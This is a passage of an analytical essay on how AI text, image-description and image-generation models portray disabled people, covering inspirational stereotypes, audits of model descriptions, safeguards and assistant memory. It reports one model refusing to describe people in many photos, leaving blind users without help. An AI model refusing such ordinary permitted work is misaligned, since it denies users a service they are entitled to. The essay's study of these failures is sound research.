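Taken strictly, this objection would also rule out a sighted novelist's blind characters, which seems too severe. Readers of a novel know that someone made the characters up, and they can criticise the author. A first-person social media post can pass for testimony, and thousands of them can crowd out what blind people say themselves. The objection is therefore much stronger when a post passes as real than when a reader asks for a story and knows where it came from.

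An experiment showing that inspirational stories reduce stigma would not refute either version of the argument, but neither version shows that anyone loses a job. Both support a charge of disrespect, and perhaps of leaving disabled people out of the conversation about their own lives, which is closer to omission than to denial.

### Objections from people who like positive portrayals

A developer might reply, with good reason, that flattering text is at least better than hostile text. In Hammer and Stutts' experiment, stories about struggling disabled people increased stigma. *Mapping Ableism* criticises media accounts that focus on pain, tragedy and cure and ignore the richness of disabled people's lives. If a model could write only tragedies or triumphs, the triumphs would be better.

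A language model can also write about a blind insurance agent having an ordinary Tuesday, so avoiding insults is a poor defence of uniform praise. Kay and colleagues found that readers were more likely to notice bias in an insult than in a compliment, so a compliment may not always be safer. Their finding may not carry over to disability, but it gives developers a reason to test both.

Impressive characters are also valuable as role models. Crittenden notes that disabled people who hope for a career in sport may need role models such as the athlete Aimee Mullins, though scholars also criticise portrayals of her. A disabled teenager who has never seen a disabled athlete may not know that such a career is possible.

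A useful role model shows how they did it, though. The teenager learns much less from "I never gave up" than from the name of a coach, the price of a racing wheelchair or an account of the first three years of training. One participant in *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism* responds to people who find the participant's achievements exceptional by crediting support and "having similar expectations placed on me as my siblings". A story that credits only determination would leave out the support and the expectations.

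Some disabled people welcome praise for their resilience, as Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge, and it would be patronising to tell them they are mistaken. But it matters who is speaking. In research on race and gender, people tended to react worse to a positive stereotype when it came from outside their group and when the speaker stated it bluntly. In one experiment, a white partner gave some Asian American participants a maths task because "all Asians are good at math". They were angrier than participants who got the same task without the remark, largely because they felt reduced to their race.

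Athletes disagree about praise as well. In *Developing Mental Toughness*, a Paralympian called Emma accepts that people can draw inspiration from some of the athletes' stories, but objects to spectators who find their efforts "really cute". She wants to prove that disability is not a bad thing. Jamie, another Paralympian, dislikes the word "superhuman" because it separates Paralympic athletes from Olympic ones, whom people simply call athletes. Both want recognition for their sport without being treated as cute or superhuman.

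Disability pride is a harder case for critics of positive portrayals because it is deliberately positive. It fits the affirmative model of Swain and French, who thought the social model didn't by itself challenge the view of disability as a tragedy. Someone can blame society for a missing ramp and still regard the impairment as tragic.

On this view, Gemini's autistic persona might be right to say that autism gives it unique perspectives. A critic who treats every expression of pride in disability as a stereotype would reject something many disabled people fought to be able to say.

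But the word "proud" conveys little by itself. Two Deaf friends might enjoy being able to chat in sign language across a noisy station platform while everyone else shouts. That example shows a particular advantage and something about how they live, whereas anyone could say "I'm proud of my journey." Pride can also have a downside. *Affects of ableism in medical education* describes work by Fritsch and Kolarova, who argue that pride and hope can help keep an ableist status quo in place, for instance when pride becomes one more way of overcoming disability.

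### Taking the disability out of the sentence

An editor can adapt Young's question about achievements to test a single sentence, by removing the disability and checking whether the praise still makes sense. Strangers have told Melissa, who co-wrote an article for the disability organisation RespectAbility (2023), that she is "doing a great job" when she is out shopping. Few people would say this to a nondisabled shopper.

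The table applies the test to five invented sentences.

| Original | Without the disability | Is it still praise? |
|---|---|---|
| "She's blind and buys her own groceries. Amazing!" | "She buys her own groceries. Amazing!" | No |
| "He's deaf, and his bread won first prize." | "His bread won first prize." | Yes |
| "A year after her stroke took her speech, she gave a toast at her son's wedding. What an achievement!" | "She gave a toast at her son's wedding. What an achievement!" | Hardly |
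| "I'm proud to be Deaf." | "I'm proud to be hearing." | It sounds odd |
| "She's autistic, and she's warm and determined." | "She's warm and determined." | Yes |

The test works for the groceries and the bread but fails for the toast, because relearning to speak is hard and the woman deserves the praise. A better comparison would keep the difficulty and change its cause. If her daughter-in-law's family spoke Polish and the woman had spent the year learning it to give the toast, most people would praise that too.

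The sentence about Deaf pride fails the test for a different reason. Hearing people have rarely had to defend being hearing, so the substituted sentence lacks a similar history. An editor who applied the test mechanically would delete a sentence that fits the affirmative model well.

The test can also hide barriers. Suppose a profile praises a wheelchair user for getting to work every day although the station has no lift. If the person didn't use a wheelchair, the commute would not earn praise, and the missing lift would seem irrelevant. Deleting the compliment would be reasonable, but deleting the whole sentence would also remove the most useful fact in the profile, that the station has no lift.

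The sentence about the warm, determined autistic woman passes even if every other autistic character in the collection is also warm and determined. An editor could approve each profile on the town's website and still publish a set in which no blind person has a job or goes climbing.

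## What a fairer portrayal would require

The goals of a fairer portrayal can conflict. Cutting back on praise may leave a model's descriptions pitying, and adding hardship may make every life sound tragic. A model that stops mentioning disability avoids both faults but leaves disabled people out.

### One post under three rules

In one of Bombieri and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini writes a post as a blind person whose "journey has had its challenges" but has also brought "incredible experiences and opportunities". The persona advocates for accessibility, says that blind people inspire one another every day, and hopes to educate and inspire readers. A developer might try to improve this post with a simple rule, and the table shows what three such rules could produce.

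| Rule | Rewritten post |
|---|---|
| Don't praise or uplift | "I've been blind since birth, and it has been difficult at times. I'd like more places to be accessible." |
| Include real hardship | "I've been blind since birth. Two buses drove past me this morning, and the job site I need doesn't work with my screen reader. I'm exhausted." |
| Mention disability only where it's relevant | "Hello! I fixed a dripping tap today and I'm very pleased with myself. Does anyone have a good recipe for rye bread?" |

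The first rule removes the flattery, but the post is still entirely about blindness. Without the praise, it describes little about the writer except difficulty, and a reader who found the original patronising might find this version pitying.

The second version describes obstacles that somebody could remove, and it sounds more like the posts by disabled Reddit users. It is probably the best of the three as a single post. But if a model applied the rule every time, all its blind personas would be exhausted, and Hammer and Stutts found that stories about struggling disabled people increased stigma.

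The third version gives the writer a pastime and some personality, which the original lacked. But readers can't tell that the writer is blind, so even many posts like it wouldn't teach them that blind people fix taps.

A writer could combine the last two: "I fixed a dripping tap today, mostly by feel because I'm blind, and only flooded the cupboard once." This too would become a cliché if every blind persona wrote cheerfully about amateur plumbing. So a developer would also have to count, across a large set of posts, how many personas have jobs, how many complain, and how many mention their disability only in passing.

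### The same picture with and without a disability

It is easier to test a rule about relevance with pictures, because anyone can check what a picture shows. Vision-language models describe pictures in words, and some blind people use them to find out what is in a photo. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, drew up five principles for such descriptions from disability law, journalism guides and accessibility standards. (Panda also led AccessEval, the earlier test of practical questions.)

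1. Mention a disability only if it is visible or necessary for understanding the scene.
2. Respect the wording that a particular community prefers, and otherwise use people-first language.
3. Describe what the picture shows, without guessing at abilities, feelings or conditions.
4. Avoid stories of exceptional struggle or inspiration, including words such as "brave".
5. Avoid pity, as in "suffering from" or "confined to".

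The fourth principle matches Young's objection to inspiration porn.

The team then gave 15 models from 2024 and 2025 the same 200 computer-generated pictures of people at work, playing sport or doing other everyday things. Each model described each picture ten times. One prompt asked only for a description of the person. The other nine also said the person might have a disability, each naming a different kind. Only the prompts introduced a disability, so a faithful description should have stayed much the same. The language model Qwen2.5-72B compared each of the nine descriptions with the plain one, without seeing the picture.

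The table shows results for six of the models as percentages of the 1,800 pairs. The last column gives the rate of guesses after the researchers added a style rule to the prompt.

| Model | Unsupported guesses | Stereotypes of struggle or inspiration | Refusals | Guesses with the style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 0 | 41.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 36.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
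| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Aya Vision 8B (open version) | 75.3 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.9 |

Guessing was by far the most common fault. In one of the article's examples, the model suggests that a woman sweeping a floor may have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some guesses were flattering. Given an image of a pilot in front of an aircraft, Aya Vision attributed his determined expression to "resilience shaped by navigating visual challenges".

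GPT-4o rarely guessed. Even counting only the pictures it described, the rate would be about 5%. But it often refused to describe the person at all, which doesn't help a blind user who wants to know who is in a photo.

These rates are hard to interpret because the prompts included an instruction to describe the person "considering they may have" a disability, so any speculation was partly a response to the prompt. The rates probably overstate how often a model would speculate without that hint.

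Inspirational language was much rarer here than in the hiring conversations Phutane and colleagues studied, perhaps because picture descriptions leave less room for admiration than discussions of a career.

The results for tone are unreliable. The article gives two figures for how often GPT-4o's tone became less positive, 86% of pairs in one place and 29% in another. Its effect sizes also appear to show that eight of the models became more positive on average when the prompt mentioned a disability, and only four became less positive.

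### What the audit's remedies did

The style rule was a one-sentence instruction to write a factual and neutral description without assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments. With it, all 15 models guessed less often, and stereotypes and pity almost disappeared. The rule didn't generally make models refuse more often, and Mistral Small 3.1's refusals fell from 35% to almost none.

GPT-4o-mini seems to be an exception, with refusals rising from 22% to 41%. But its results under the rule are nearly identical to GPT-4o's, including two figures that match to the second decimal place. The article may have printed one model's results twice by mistake.

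Panda and colleagues also tried changing the models themselves. They had models describe 1,045 photos, each of one person, with and without a mention of disability. Whenever the judge found a fault in the version with the mention, they trained the model to prefer the version without it. In the two small models they tested, this reduced guessing more than the style rule did and eliminated the stereotypes and pity.

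A model trained this way might also learn to avoid mentioning disability altogether, because the preferred description always came from a prompt that didn't mention it. If the model then described a wheelchair tennis match as two women playing tennis, a blind listener wouldn't learn that the players use wheelchairs, which sighted viewers could see.

The audit can't show whether this happens. It left out the first principle, on relevance, because its prompts already mentioned disability. A follow-up would need to use pictures with visible wheelchairs, canes and hearing aids, and count missing mentions of disability as well as unnecessary ones.

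### How safeguards can change pictures

Developers of image generators have tried to make the people in their images more varied. For *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated images in July 2025 with two models from 2023, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, and compared them. OpenAI had filtered DALL·E 3's training data and added measures to block sensitive requests and diversify the people it shows. Stable Diffusion XL has looser controls.

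Both models responded to the prompt "a person with a disability" with images that most resembled their pictures of people with mobility impairments. This tendency was weaker in DALL·E 3, whose images also varied more.

Three people compared pairs of images depicting depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and in 66 of 93 judgments they found DALL·E 3's image more negative than Stable Diffusion's. DALL·E 3 often placed a lone figure in a dark setting. An automatic measure gave the opposite result, rating the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion's images and 88% of DALL·E 3's. Tian and colleagues think the measure missed cues such as posture and background.

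They suggest that measures meant to add variety may also have added clichéd details. This is possible, but the two models differ in much more than their safeguards. DALL·E 3 also relies on ChatGPT to refine the user's prompt, so a request for a person with depression might become a request for someone beside a rainy window before the image is generated. The human ratings are also weak evidence, since only one of the three raters showed a statistically significant preference. A better test would compare the same model with its safeguards on and off.

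Adding details to the prompt doesn't solve the problem. For *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) generated 119,680 images with 17 models. In every model, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced pictures with wheelchairs. Older white women appeared about 20 times as often in pictures of a mobility-impaired person as in pictures of a person with no stated impairment.

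The disabled people in the pictures scored higher on an automatic measure of competence when the prompt included an activity, such as reading a book, and higher on warmth when it included an age, race or gender. Neither change made the pictures much more varied.

### Rules about style

A style rule takes almost no effort to add, and the audit gives direct evidence that one can work. But "factual and neutral" is a poor standard outside tasks like describing a photo, because readers expect opinions and personality in a story or a social media post. A rule against character judgments would also rule out characters such as a grumpy deaf uncle or a vain wheelchair user, who might be the least stereotyped in a collection. A ban on words such as "proud" would prevent the model from expressing disability pride.

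An instruction to avoid ableism also worked less well in the résumé experiment, and interview prompts may do more than a prohibition.

A rule's wording determines whether it covers flattering stereotypes. A rule against "demeaning" stereotypes, for example, might let through a picture of a saintly blind man. Tian and colleagues describe safeguards for DALL·E 3 that include lists of blocked words and programs that screen prompts and images. These would probably let the picture through too, just as the text filters missed compliments.

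The rule would have to name flattering stereotypes. Journalists already have such a rule. The style guide of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, one of the audit's sources, recommends mentioning disability only when it is relevant and avoiding both tragic and inspirational framing.

### Disabled authors and disabled readers

Text written by disabled people could teach a model facts that outsiders get wrong. So could material from disability organisations, which participants in Gadiraju and colleagues' study suggested using. None of the studies described here trained a model on such text and then measured how it portrayed disabled people.

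A fairer portrayal would depend heavily on which text a model learns from. A model that learned to match Bombieri and colleagues' Reddit collection perfectly would write a negative post about half the time and mention disability every time. To learn that blind people bake bread, a model needs a blind baker's posts about bread and the information that the baker is blind, which someone would have to ask the baker to disclose.

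Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who reuse anonymous public posts might inadvertently reveal who wrote them, or cause distress by taking them out of context. Using only posts whose writers gave permission would reduce the ethical problem, but it would also favour people who are comfortable speaking publicly about disability, many of them probably campaigners.

DisaBench showed that disabled annotators can catch faults that automatic filters miss. They can therefore help test a remedy, but finding a fault doesn't fix it. A developer could go further and train a model on disabled readers' preferences. But training that always followed the majority preference would impose it on everyone else, including disabled people who disagree.

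The recent studies of images made little use of disabled raters. Tian and colleagues' three raters were not disabled, and Lichtenberg and colleagues used no human annotators because they had so many images.

According to the audit's abstract, its annotators had lived experience of disability, but the appendix describes one as having worked with accessibility technology and the other as a sighted language-technology practitioner. They checked 120 descriptions, all concerning vision impairment, and agreed well with the automatic judge. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that the judge could detect guesses about blindness, but it doesn't show that autistic or deaf people would accept the judge's assessments of descriptions of them.

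### Tailoring text to one person

Bombieri and colleagues doubt that any rule for a whole group can work, because disabled people disagree about praise for their resilience. They argue that a model should therefore adapt to the experience of the individual it represents, but they didn't build or test such a system.

Their proposal fits requests that people make about themselves. A woman who asks for help with her dating profile can say whether she wants to mention her depression and in what tone. But when a company orders 500 fictional characters for a training course, there is no such person to consult, and a model that adapted the characters to the company's taste might supply the inspiring ones the company expected.

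Tailoring also requires information about the user, which many assistants now store from one conversation for use in later ones. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Tazike and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had cut back on using them. Seven welcomed this memory because it spared them from repeatedly explaining their needs. That can be a considerable help to someone who types slowly.

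But assistants also used the stored facts where they didn't apply. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant was planning a trip and kept getting recommendations for the same wheelchair-taxi company.

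Telling an assistant about a disability didn't guarantee sensible advice. One that had been told a participant had muscular dystrophy suggested getting up and taking a walk.

This kind of memory could make stereotyping worse. In the persona studies, a mention of disability was enough to change what models wrote about. If an assistant carries that mention into every conversation, the same associations may appear in a cover letter or a birthday toast. The interviews don't test this, but one participant's experience shows what it might look like. Where a text described the participant as an author "with" multiple sclerosis, a writing tool suggested "despite having" instead. The participant, who is proud to be disabled, objected that the edit presented the disability as an obstacle to their achievements.

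Users can lose privacy even when the writing improves. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked. It had saved health-related information about 35% of the users. One of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees had written about their disability in an assistant's settings and was later quickly rejected for an internship at the company behind an assistant they used. The interviewee wondered whether the company had looked at their history. Nothing in the study shows that it had, but an applicant has no easy way to find out.

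Willingness to share information depends heavily on who receives it. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

An assistant could tailor its responses less intrusively by storing a user's preference without the diagnosis. Half of the people interviewed already talked to assistants this way, asking for text without stray asterisks, for example, or for places a wheelchair can reach. A user could also write "don't end on an uplifting note" without mentioning depression. Such an instruction can still hint at a disability, but it reveals less than a medical label and is more precise about what the model should do.

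Deciding when a stored preference should apply is harder. Eight participants discussed a control that would let them choose, message by message, what an assistant remembers, and four of them rejected it. One explained that they couldn't say in advance when a fact would become relevant. Taheri and colleagues propose that assistants use a fact only in the kind of task it came from, tell the user when they are using it, and let the user remove it with one action. They haven't yet tested these designs with users.
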